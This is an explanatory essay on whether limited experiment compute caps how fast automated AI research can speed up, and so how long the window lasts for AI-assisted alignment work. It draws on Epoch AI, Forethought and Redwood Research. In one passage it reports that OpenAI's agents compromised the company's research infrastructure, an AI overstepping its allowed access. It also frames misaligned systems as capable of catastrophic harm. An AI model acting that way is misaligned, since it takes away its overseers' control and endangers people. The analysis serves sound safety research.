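# Experiment compute and the length of the AI-assisted alignment window

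## What AI research consumes, and why that bears on the time available for alignment

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and on detecting when they do not. People have done most of this work so far, but AI systems can now write code, run experiments and interpret results, so they can take over a growing part of it. The alignment window is the period that begins when AI systems can help substantially with alignment research and ends when a system with the wrong aims could do catastrophic, irreparable harm.

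OpenAI wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Research acceleration* (2026), the company says this system could also be an automated alignment researcher. But OpenAI also says that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace, and that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

Neither the start nor the end of the window has an exact date. By its own measurements, OpenAI already has an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks of up to a few days under human direction, though people had to step in on over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. The window may therefore be partly open now. Its end is hard to date because a model can become dangerous in one field before another. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical capabilities in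 cyberattack, although its skill at setting research priorities was more modest.

Still, it helps to treat the two ends as two levels of capability. The length of the window is the distance between them divided by the average speed at which AI covers it. Suppose, for illustration, that the distance equals four years of progress at today's pace. The window then lasts two years if AI research runs at twice today's speed, and less than five months if it runs at ten times today's speed.

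The window opens when AI systems can do good alignment research, but those systems can very probably also do good research on making AI more capable, and companies have strong reasons to use them for that. How long the window lasts therefore depends heavily on how much automated researchers accelerate AI research as a whole.

A short window would be a problem even if AI systems did a great deal of alignment work in it, because some necessary steps take calendar time. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that sudden increases in capability leave less time to put technical and social safeguards in place. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes the similar point that safeguards that were adequate when designed could quickly become insufficient.

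Companies can also slow their research on purpose. After its agents compromised its research infrastructure in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and in August it added further restrictions on Astra. In the week after those restrictions, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but other models took up about 85% of the computing power those models lost. Restricting one model therefore may not reduce the total amount of research by much.

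### Software progress and its inputs

AI improves through more and better chips and through software progress, which means gains in capability or efficiency from better algorithms, data and methods. Forethought, a research organisation, counts nearly everything except hardware as software, including the structure of the neural network, the training procedure, and the "scaffolding" of tools and prompts around a finished model. It estimates that efficiency doubles about every six months. This is a compromise between eight months for training, which is probably too slow because it leaves out improvements made after the main training, and about four months for running models, which is probably too fast because it includes cheaper hardware. Fears of a very short window centre on software because it can improve on the chips a company already has, while new chips take time to design and manufacture.

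Software progress needs both cognitive labour, which is the thinking and coding that people or AI systems put into research, and experiment compute, which is the computer time spent testing research ideas. For example, a researcher who thinks a different mix of training data will help usually has to run experiments to find out. She trains one small model on the old mix and another on the new one, then compares them. If the result looks good, she repeats the test at larger sizes before proposing the change for the company's next big model.

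That last step, the final training run, is a separate use of compute. So is running AI workers: an automated researcher is a program, and it occupies chips whenever it thinks. Cunningham and colleagues keep these uses apart in their model of AI progress, and for good reason, since a company can have plenty of chips for running AI workers and too few for testing what they propose. (Serving paying customers takes a further share of a company's chips, but contributes to research only indirectly, by bringing in money.)

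Automation changes the balance between cognitive labour and experiment compute. Each improvement in software lets the same chips run more AI workers, or better ones. Forethought expects that soon after AI research is fully automated, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Experiment compute does not automatically grow in a comparable way. Whether this matters depends on how far cognitive labour can replace experiments.

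### Complements and substitutes

Economists call two inputs complements when adding more of one does little without more of the other, and substitutes when one can replace the other. In a bakery, bakers and oven time are complements. If the owner hires ten more bakers but keeps her one oven, output rises a little because the extra bakers load it faster and spoil fewer batches, but then it stops rising. For kneading dough, bakers and machines are substitutes, so an owner who cannot find staff can buy machines and lose very little.

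The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. Suppose a bakery makes a fixed amount of bread as cheaply as it can, and oven time becomes slightly more expensive relative to wages. The bakery will use less oven time and more labour. σ is the percentage fall in the ratio of oven time to labour for each 1% rise in the relative price of oven time.

Suppose the price of oven time doubles relative to the price of labour. If σ is 0, the owner changes nothing, because the recipe requires a fixed ratio of oven time to labour. If σ is 0.5, she uses about 29% less oven time per hour of labour. If σ is 1, she uses half as much, and each input's share of her spending stays the same. If σ is 2, she uses three quarters less.

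Inputs are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. This threshold matters most when one input becomes extremely plentiful. Under the formula economists usually use, even an unlimited supply of one input can raise output only to a ceiling set by the other if σ is below 1, but there is no ceiling if σ is 1 or above.

Economists also use "elasticity" in a second sense, and both senses appear in the literature on AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues mostly mean the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1%, so an elasticity of 0.5 in their model does not mean σ = 0.5. The two quantities are connected because, once experiments become the bottleneck, the payoff from more capable AI workers falls faster when labour is harder to substitute for compute.

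### How laboratories divide their compute

The most familiar figure in this debate is that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to something other than final training runs. It comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. Press reports based on investor documents put OpenAI's compute bill for that year at $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models for users, and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, doubled the research item to $2 billion, and added the $3 billion for training to get $5 billion for research and development.

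It then estimated the cost of the final training runs behind the released models. For GPT-4.5 it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Mid-range values give a cost of $400 million to $500 million. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts the total for the released models at about $500 million, so GPT-4.5 accounts for most of it.

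The underlying documents date from September 2024 and include a projection for the last quarter of that year. The two-year assumption is also a guess, but changing it would make little difference. The final runs would make up about 12% of the total with one year and about 8% with three.

A bigger uncertainty is what the 90% includes. Besides ordinary experiments, it covers synthetic data (training text that other models write), basic research and models that OpenAI never released. It is also a share of spending. Chips sit idle more often between experiments than during a carefully prepared final run, so the share of actual calculation is probably lower. For experiment compute, 90% is best read as an upper limit.

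Other developers show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu applied nearly the same method to MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to disclose their compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), Morrison, Smith and Strubell counted the chip-hours behind OLMo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) covers the speech model Moshi.

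| Developer or model | What the total covers | Share of final training runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion of R&D compute, 2024 | 9.6% | Denain and Wu |
| MiniMax | $141 million of R&D compute, last quarter of 2024 to third quarter of 2025 | 22.6% | Denain and Wu |
| Z.ai | $216 million of R&D compute, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | Denain and Wu |
| OLMo 3 | 8.34 million GPU-hours, without data generation | 17.8% | Morrison and colleagues |
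| Moshi | Compute for the whole project | Under 4% | *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* |

The OLMo 3 count is the most direct of these, since the models' developers had their own records and left synthetic data out of the total. Development took 82.2% of the GPU-hours, up from about 50% in the group's earlier work. The share was 68.5% for pretraining, the first and largest stage, and above 91% for every later stage. Morrison and colleagues attribute the rise to the number of stages, each with its own settings to search. But the models are small by current standards, at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and a company preparing a very large final run might divide its compute differently.

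Some development compute produces no knowledge. Failed experiments took 10% of the compute behind Moshi, and debugging runs took another 3.9%, about as much as training the final model. More careful researchers, human or automated, could presumably have saved some of that. This is one modest way better thinking can replace compute, even where the two are mostly complements.

These companies also spend more on compute than on staff. In Epoch AI's breakdown of 2025 spending, MiniMax spent about three times as much on R&D compute as on staff, and Z.ai about two and a half times as much. Anthropic's figures, which are based on press reports, are $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.9 billion for staff and all other non-compute costs combined.

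The least documented part of AI research's compute use is the amount that goes to running AI workers. In its July 2026 launch post, *GPT‑5.6*, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not publish the share itself. Growth of that size means the share was at most 1% at the start of the year, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it is now 5% or 50%. By mid-August OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour.

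### How fast the inputs have grown

Until recently, staff and chips grew at roughly similar rates. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on Epoch AI's database of AI companies and other sources, estimate that total staff at frontier laboratories grew by a factor of two to three a year over 2023–2025. They cite growth of 3.3 times a year for the world's stock of AI computing power. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 2.5 times a year since 2024, but this is for the computing power of chips sold each quarter rather than the total stock, so it does not simply replace the older figure.

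Anthropic's spending on compute has recently grown faster than its headcount. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, some 2.7 times as many as a year before, while compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months of the year were about 4.3 times those of the same period in 2025. Both numbers are imperfect measures of research inputs, because the employees include salespeople and lawyers and much of the compute serves customers. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's total compute commitment for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before.

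Because the number of researchers and the stock of chips have grown together, history offers little evidence about what happens when only one of them grows. That would be the situation if AI research had a large automated workforce but a nearly fixed stock of chips.

### The dispute

Some researchers, several of them at Epoch AI, argue that cognitive labour and experiment compute are strong complements. They think a company could run millions of automated researchers and still have to wait for chips to test their ideas, so software progress would speed up only by a limited factor and the alignment window would last years. Others expect a window of months because they think cognitive labour can largely replace experiments, with better researchers choosing more informative tests and wasting fewer of them. Forethought accepts that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at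 once and would slow progress, but argues that more efficient algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, and that the first systems able to automate AI research fully could create dramatically more advanced ones within months. The disagreement is partly about the value of σ and partly about whether the tests that matter have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, being able to run small tests with less compute helps much less.

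## The argument that fixed compute puts a ceiling on research speed

The case for a long alignment window starts from the need to test ideas on chips, because nobody can calculate in advance which ones will work. Better researchers waste fewer tests, but they can't speed up research this way once no tests are wasted. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 test runs a month and one in ten leads to an improvement. Researchers with perfect judgement would find 100 improvements a month instead of ten. Adding more researchers would then achieve nothing unless the company bought more chips or learned to get answers from smaller tests.

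The pace would eventually fall below that limit, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, a pattern economists describe as ideas getting harder to find. If later improvements take two test runs each, the perfect researchers would drop to 50 improvements a month. On a fixed stock of chips, progress would speed up when automated researchers arrived, reach a maximum, and then slow down.

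Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, sets out both steps in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note he wrote mainly to dispute them. A software intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI systems improve their own software, without additional hardware. Davidson considers the compute bottleneck the best objection to this idea, and he takes the most precise version of the objection from a post by two Epoch AI researchers.

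### Who makes the argument

The post is Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, which Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett published in early 2025 while working at the institute. It appeared in a weekly newsletter that Erdil led. Erdil (2024), in *Announcing Gradient Updates*, described the newsletter as less formal than a full-length paper. On the *Gradient Updates* page, Epoch AI says that posts reflect their authors' views and that Epoch as a whole does not necessarily endorse them. The bottleneck argument is therefore the view of some people who worked at Epoch AI, and the institute has not adopted it as a finding.

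Even the two co-authors, Erdil and Barnett, differ a good deal about the future of AI. In *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast conversation, they guessed when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running. Erdil said about 35 years and Barnett 10 to 15. They agreed that AI would change the world mostly by doing ordinary work throughout the economy, and much less through a data centre full of brilliant researchers. Erdil's reason was that scientific progress depends on many inputs, so automating mathematics, for instance, would leave all the other bottlenecks in place.

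Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, defended the same position alongside Erdil in an April 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Both had just left Epoch for Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs across the economy.

### The evidence its holders cite

Erdil and Barnett accept that automated AI research could accelerate itself. Using earlier Epoch AI estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find in several kinds of software, they conclude that runaway acceleration would be about as likely as not if researchers' effort were the only input. But they think research also needs data from experiments. In that case, the acceleration lasts only until compute runs short, and getting more chips takes physical work. AI could speed up that work, but only if companies had already deployed it widely in the semiconductor supply chain and probably in the industries that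 supply that chain.

Their main evidence that experiments matter is that experiment compute and software progress have grown at similar rates. Of the kinds of software they compared, AI had the fastest growth in both, at about three to four times a year. Besiroglu told Patel that the two rates also match in other software. Traditional software has improved by roughly 30% a year, about as fast as the chips it runs on. AI software did the same until deep learning arrived, when its progress and its use of compute accelerated together.

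Patel replied that two things can rise together without one causing the other. Erdil and Barnett acknowledge that even if compute did cause the progress, the match would show only that compute is useful, not whether labour can replace it. A company that doubles its experiments should make faster progress whether σ is 0.5 or 2.

Besiroglu also pointed out that new algorithms tend to come from companies with many chips more often than from universities. Many of the big advances were about using hardware well. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, made better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. FlashAttention runs one of the transformer's main steps faster on a chip, and developers can use the Chinchilla scaling law to decide how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. This is weak evidence of complementarity, since the companies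 with the most chips also pay the highest salaries and attract many of the best researchers, and FlashAttention came largely from a university group.

Patel offered OpenAI as a counterexample, since it overtook Google DeepMind despite starting with much less compute. Erdil answered that compute and good research complement each other, so either can be the scarce input. A badly run laboratory wastes its chips, and a better team with fewer chips can beat it. He compared AI research to an army, in which excellent leadership achieves little with only 100 soldiers. Materials are easier to substitute, he said, because an aircraft maker without aluminium can use a worse metal and accept higher fuel costs.

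His answer removes the contradiction, but it also means that the success of small, talented teams cannot count against the theory, so testing it requires some other kind of evidence. Erdil and Besiroglu both said there is little of it. Nobody has seen what happens when a whole industry has 30 times less compute. Besiroglu knew of laboratories that give several training teams different amounts of compute and staff, but none had published the results. He thought even those results might not settle much, because companies rarely scale compute and staff very unequally.

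In the Epoch AI post, Erdil and Barnett also cite the history of automation in research. Software libraries, coding assistants and labour-saving laboratory equipment have already taken over large parts of researchers' work, yet science has not accelerated dramatically. They admit that this is evidence about how tasks within research complement one another, and only indirectly about how researchers and experiments do. It is also the most dated part of their case, because they wrote more than a year before agents at OpenAI worked about three times as many hours as the research staff.

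### Scarce compute inside a company

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, reached a similar conclusion from his experience training models. He wrote Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) in response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in which AI systems speed up AI research by a factor of two at first and eventually by 100 or more. Lambert thinks gains that large would require research to consist almost entirely of problems with a clear score, such as getting more calculations out of a chip. In his experience research is much messier, and researchers look through data, build up intuitions and sometimes launch a big training run on a hunch. While working on the Tülu 3 model, his team found that a small set of synthetic instruction-following examples also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He considers this a lucky find and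 doubts that steadily optimising a score would have led to it.

Much of this concerns the quality of cognitive labour, and that part of Lambert's case weakens if AI systems acquire good research judgement, whatever the value of σ. The rest of the Interconnects essay is about compute. Lambert thinks progress depends too closely on growing compute to become a self-sustaining loop. He also doubts that companies would let automated researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of compute, because every leading laboratory is short of it and most of it goes to fairly predictable improvements for the next model. But managers could change their minds if automated researchers turned out to use compute well.

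Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* (2025) adds that automated researchers and experiments compete for the same chips. It guesses that an AI company uses roughly 60% of its compute for customers, 30% for training the next model and 10% for experiments. Running automated researchers would take chips from one of these uses, and taking them from experiments would worsen the existing shortage. If an automated researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best human, the company should therefore run no copies.

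The guess of 10% is probably too low, since OpenAI's 2024 spending leaves room for a far larger share. The conclusion that a company would run no copies is also stronger than complementarity alone can justify. It holds if extra labour adds nothing (σ = 0). With σ at 0.5 or 0.7, extra labour still adds something, so a company would give up some experiments to run some automated researchers. But automated researchers do compete with experiments for chips, so "fixed compute" can in practice mean less compute for experiments than before.

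### The formula and the ceiling

To get from "compute matters" to a number, Davidson uses the CES function, whose initials stand for constant elasticity of substitution. Economists normally use it to predict output from labour and capital. In his Forethought note it predicts the pace of software progress:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research, K is experiment compute and L is cognitive labour. Each is measured as a multiple of its level today, so Y = 1 when K = 1 and L = 1. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At today's mix, 1% more compute raises the pace by α%, and 1% more labour raises it by (1 − α)%. The exponent ρ = (σ − 1)/σ expresses how easily one input replaces the other. It is negative when the inputs are complements and positive when they are substitutes.

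If compute stays at today's level (K = 1), the formula becomes Y = [α + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ). When ρ is negative, L^ρ is 1 divided by a positive power of L, so it shrinks toward zero as labour grows. The pace of research therefore approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). For example, if α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2) = 4.

When ρ is positive, L^ρ grows without limit and so does the pace. At ρ = 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas case, Y = K^α × L^(1−α), which has no ceiling but gives diminishing returns to labour. With α = 0.5, the pace grows with the square root of labour, so 100 times the labour makes progress ten times as fast.

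Davidson uses α = 0.5 throughout, which gives the two inputs equal weight at today's mix. The table shows the pace of software progress, as a multiple of today's, for several values of ρ with compute fixed.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour | Speed ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
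| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 6.8 | 23 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 36 | 1,024 |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | None |

A ceiling of 5.7 is a very strong claim. It means that even if a company today had unlimited researchers, each far more capable than any human, its software would improve less than six times as fast as it does now.

Although the ceilings differ enormously, the paces at modest amounts of labour are similar. With ten times today's labour, every value of ρ from −0.4 to 0 gives a pace between 2.4 and 3.2. If a company increased its labour tenfold and measured the result, it would be hard to distinguish a ceiling of 6 from no ceiling. The difference becomes obvious only at labour increases that no company has yet tried. The value of ρ also affects how quickly the pace approaches its ceiling. With 100 times today's labour, the pace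 is more than two thirds of its maximum at ρ = −0.4, but less than a fifth at ρ = −0.2.

People argue less about α, but it also has a large effect on the ceiling. At ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 20 if α is 0.3 and only 2.4 if α is 0.7. Inference Magazine quotes a researcher on Google DeepMind's Gemini models as saying that the programme would probably be about five times faster with ten times the compute, which hints that α might be high. To match that estimate, α has to be about 0.79 at ρ = −0.4, which gives a ceiling of 1.8, or about 0.75 at ρ = −0.2, which gives a ceiling of 4.3. The remark probably overstates how much software progress depends on experiments, because it was casual and because a model programme with more compute also benefits from larger final training runs. Still, anyone who takes the remark seriously should expect lower ceilings than those in the table.

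### Where the value of 0.7 comes from

No study had measured σ for AI research when Erdil and Barnett wrote, so they borrowed a value from US manufacturing. Oberfield and Raval had estimated in 2014 that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital there is about 0.7. Their estimate, which they built from data on individual plants, accounts for two effects of a change in wages. Each plant shifts somewhat between workers and machines, and production moves between plants that rely more on workers and those that rely more on machines.

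In their Epoch AI post, Erdil and Barnett claim that a σ of 0.7 would make a software explosion fizzle out after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Davidson rounds the corresponding ρ to −0.4, which caps the speed of progress at about 6 times today's pace. Without rounding, ρ is −0.43 and the cap is 5. But this limits only the speed of progress, and their claim is about the total gain. At six times today's pace, software could still improve a thousandfold if the pace held for long enough, so their claim also requires ideas to get harder to find. Davidson says he does not know how they arrived at "less than an order of magnitude".

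Other economic estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, according to the Forethought note. Davidson cites this range second-hand and does not list the studies behind it. It corresponds to a σ between 0.45 and 0.87 and, with α = 0.5, to ceilings between 1.8 and 102. At the lower end, unlimited superhuman researchers could not double the pace of progress. At the upper end, they could make four years' worth of progress in about two weeks. Labour and capital are complements in all of these estimates from other industries, but only the lower and middle parts of the range imply a ceiling low enough to guarantee a long alignment window.

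Erdil and Barnett offer the value of σ from manufacturing only as an example. They say that no good estimate exists for AI research and accept that σ might be 1 or higher there. But because complementarity is common in the rest of the economy, they think a software explosion should be considered unlikely until someone shows that AI research is an exception. Davidson thinks it probably is, with ρ between −0.2 and 0.

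### When progress would run away

A speed ceiling and a runaway process are different things, and an equation for growth connects them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the improvement of software over time as

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, and dA/dt is how fast it increases. F is the CES function of experiment compute and cognitive labour, and θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for the partial duplication of effort when many researchers work at the same time.

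The exponent φ describes how past progress affects further progress. In his interview with Patel, Besiroglu said that earlier discoveries make researchers more productive but also use up the easy ideas. With constant research effort, the percentage growth rate stays constant if φ is 1. It falls if φ is below 1, as ideas get harder to find, and rises if φ is above 1.

Once an AI system can do everything a human researcher does, L becomes the number of human researchers plus the number of AI workers the company can run. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI workers, so L grows in proportion to A. Whitfill and Wu then ask when this loop produces explosive growth with all hardware held fixed. Their conditions are simpler to state using r, the returns to software research, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. In this equation,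 r equals λ/(1 − φ) as long as φ is below 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth | The same condition in terms of r, if φ is below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | r > 1 |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − α)λ > 1 | r > 1/(1 − α), which is 2 if α = 0.5 |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | No value of r is enough |

σ matters because it determines how much extra labour contributes as labour becomes abundant. Let s be the percentage by which research input F rises when labour rises by 1%. Growth accelerates as long as r × s is greater than 1. When σ is above 1, s rises towards 1 as the number of AI workers grows, so the condition becomes r > 1. In the Cobb-Douglas case, s stays at 1 − α. When σ is below 1, s falls towards zero because the additional workers are all waiting for the same experiments. Then r × s eventually drops below 1 and the acceleration stops, however large r is.

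This also gives a way to reconstruct Erdil and Barnett's claim about a tenfold gain. If we start from today's mix with α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, and labour grows only as fast as software improves, growth never accelerates when r is 2 or less. When r is 3, growth accelerates until software is 5.7 times as efficient as at the start, then begins to slow. For the acceleration to continue through a tenfold gain, r would have to be above about 3.5, which is high. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* reports estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models that leave a substantial chance that r is above 1, but their wide uncertainty ranges also include values below 1.

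Software would keep improving after the acceleration stopped, but more slowly. With research input close to its maximum, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1−φ) times as long as the one before, or 41% longer if φ is 0.5.

If σ is below 1, an explosion is possible only if φ is above 1, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible, though not impossible. With φ above 1, an explosion would not require AI workers. A fixed group of human researchers with a fixed stock of chips would be enough, because their progress would keep making further progress easier. Companies' behavior does not suggest this. Frontier laboratories keep adding staff and compute quickly, which would be a strange use of money if constant effort produced accelerating results. This is not proof, since competition would push them to expand in any case, and no leading laboratory has kept its inputs constant long enough to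 find out.

So the plausibility of an explosion depends heavily on σ. If σ is above 1, an explosion is plausible because r may well be above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r has to meet a higher threshold, although Davidson judges that the returns to software research are well above it. If σ is below 1, an explosion is nearly ruled out. Whitfill and Wu's own estimates of σ fall on both sides of 1, depending on how they define the compute input.

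The alignment window can be short even without an explosion. An explosion in this mathematical sense is growth that accelerates without end, and a system can become catastrophically dangerous long before that. With ρ = −0.2, there is no explosion unless φ is above 1, but 100 times the labour would still multiply the initial pace by six. The length of the window depends on how much progress happens before research slows down, and that depends on how capable AI already is when automated research begins.

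Besiroglu's view also depends on timing. When Patel asked how likely a software-only explosion would be if AI reached human level as early as 2027, he answered "quite high". He reasoned that companies would not have had time to add much compute by then, so software would have to account for much of the progress. His scepticism about an explosion is therefore linked to his expectation that human-level AI will arrive later, after a much larger build-up of hardware.

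## Objections to the formula and to values borrowed from manufacturing

Davidson objects mainly to using a value of σ from US manufacturing to calculate a speed ceiling for AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also objects to the CES function, because he thinks it is a poor fit for how AI research has grown since 2012.

### Why estimates from manufacturing may be too low

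Economists often estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two. Automated AI research could raise the ratio of labour to experiment compute by a factor of many thousands. In his Forethought note, Davidson points out that nobody has tested the CES function over such a range, and that economists use it largely because it is mathematically convenient. This is a good reason to distrust any ceiling calculated from the function, although the true ceiling could be lower or higher.

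His other reasons do suggest a higher value. Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, and the Cobb-Douglas case (ρ = 0) describes economic growth well over the very long run. The economist Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this is because production methods can change over time. A factory that suddenly doubles its staff has too few machines for them, but over the years its managers can adopt methods that suit a larger workforce. Davidson expects something similar in AI research. Millions of automated researchers would at first spend much of their time waiting for chips, then reorganise research to need fewer experiments. Human organisations take years to make such changes, but AI workers that think very fast might make them in days or weeks.

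The weak point is the speed of the reorganisation. Manufacturers learn which new methods work partly by trying them. If automated researchers also have to run experiments to learn how to work with fewer experiments, thinking faster shortens only part of the process.

Davidson also credits Greenblatt with an extreme example in which AI workers simulate an experiment by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Labour can therefore fully replace experiment compute in principle, so a negative ρ cannot hold in every case. In practice, the AI workers run on chips and would use far more compute than the experiment they replaced, so Davidson treats the example only as a curiosity.

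Another objection is that economic estimates measure the effect of more workers, while automated researchers may also be smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Someone who believes in a ceiling can reply that better researchers count as more labour, and that the ceiling holds for any amount of labour. Davidson's point works only if better researchers also learn more from each experiment, for example by choosing more informative tests or stopping hopeless ones early. They plausibly would, but these gains would stop once no experiments were being wasted.

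### Cheaper experiments and other routes to progress

A stronger objection is that research needs experiments, and compute matters only because it is needed to run them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability with the same chips. Software progress then increases both research labor and the number of experiments, whereas the ceiling argument holds experiments fixed.

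The growth equation from the previous section shows how much this changes. Let K be the chips used for experiments and M the chips that run AI workers. If better software makes both proportionally more productive, the equation becomes

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(A × K, A × M)^λ = θ × A^(φ+λ) × F(K, M)^λ

The second step works because doubling both inputs of the CES function doubles its output. Software progress now accelerates whenever φ + λ > 1, which is equivalent to r > 1 when φ < 1. This holds for every value of σ because experiments and AI workers grow together, so neither becomes scarce relative to the other. Complementarity therefore blocks an explosion only if experiments that need less compute at a given capability level stop being useful.

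Davidson adds that AI research may offer several routes to more capable systems, and only one of them has to work. Automated researchers could extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, improve the scaffolding around finished models, or have models generate training data for their successors. They would choose whichever route needed the least compute. But testing scaffolding and training data also takes compute, and nobody knows how much progress any of these routes allows before it needs large experiments.

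### Davidson's range and his probability

Davidson's range for ρ comes mostly from thinking about the ceiling directly. He considered what an unlimited number of superhuman researchers could do with today's chips, such as running smaller tests or optimising every layer of the software, and discussed the question with AI researchers. He concluded that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. With α = 0.5, those ceilings correspond to ρ = −0.3 and ρ = −0.2, so he thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The earlier Forethought report he co-wrote assumed ρ = 0, which he now considers a little too high.

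The range is therefore a judgement about the maximum speed of research, expressed as values of ρ. It also depends on α, because a ceiling of 30 requires a ρ of about −0.10 if α is 0.7, and about −0.35 if α is 0.3. Davidson acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, and thinks somebody should explore that position.

He also says that the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. This understates the difference for the alignment window. With a thousand times today's labour, the formula gives a pace of about 10 at ρ = −0.2 and about 32 at ρ = 0, so the time available also differs about threefold.

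Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, despite compute bottlenecks, at 10–40%, an estimate he calls very tentative. He defines an explosion as an increase of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware. Effective compute expresses software progress as an equivalent increase in compute. A tenfold increase means that new methods produce a model as good as one that would have needed ten times the compute without them.

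Five orders of magnitude is about 16.6 doublings. If software efficiency now doubles every six months, that is more than eight years of progress at today's pace, so fitting it into one year would require research to average over eight times that pace. A ceiling of 5.7 would rule this out. Greenblatt's median guess in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* is even higher, at about six orders of magnitude in the first year after full automation, if the company goes as fast as it can.

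### The mismatch between compute and labour

Greenblatt bases his objection to the formula on the growth of AI research since 2012, when the image-recognition network AlexNet set off the deep learning boom. He estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by around eight orders of magnitude over the following 13 years. Labour on frontier AI research grew by three or perhaps four, and by only about two after adjusting for quality and the inefficiency of large teams. If the two inputs were strong complements, such unequal growth should have made one of them a hard limit. But AI companies still pay enormous salaries for good researchers, and those researchers still ask for more compute.

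Suppose that compute and labour mattered equally in 2012, so 1% more of either raised the pace of research by 0.5%. Suppose also that compute has since grown by a factor of 10^8 and labour by a factor of 10^3.5. With ρ = −0.4, the formula implies that 1% more compute would now raise the pace by less than 0.02%, so companies would be wasting nearly everything they spend on additional experiments. The increase would be about 0.11% with ρ = −0.2 and still 0.5% with ρ = 0.

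Spending patterns also count against complementarity. If σ is below 1 and chips get cheaper relative to staff, compute should take a falling share of the budget. Greenblatt sees no sign of that, and the companies with published accounts spend far more on research compute than on staff.

He also imagines a company whose only researcher is Bob, an average employee who thinks ten times more slowly than usual. If someone in Bob's world applied the formula with ρ = −0.4 and α = 0.5, they would conclude that even billions of superintelligent researchers could make progress only a few times faster. This is absurd, because ordinary AI companies are already much faster than Bob. Davidson replied that α cannot be 0.5 in Bob's world, since Bob cannot use the chips he already has and more would be worthless to him. In the real world, companies want more of both inputs, so giving them equal weight is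 reasonable. This answers the example about Bob, but Davidson found the historical argument compelling and said it made him more confident that ρ is above −0.2 in the simple version of the formula.

### Near-frontier experiments

The simple version treats all experiment compute as alike. Many people who worry about bottlenecks have a different scarce input in mind: near-frontier experiments, whose size is a fixed, sizeable fraction of the largest current training run. Davidson uses 1% as an example. If C is a company's total compute and C_f is the compute for its largest training run, the number of near-frontier experiments it can run is

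E = 100 × C / C_f

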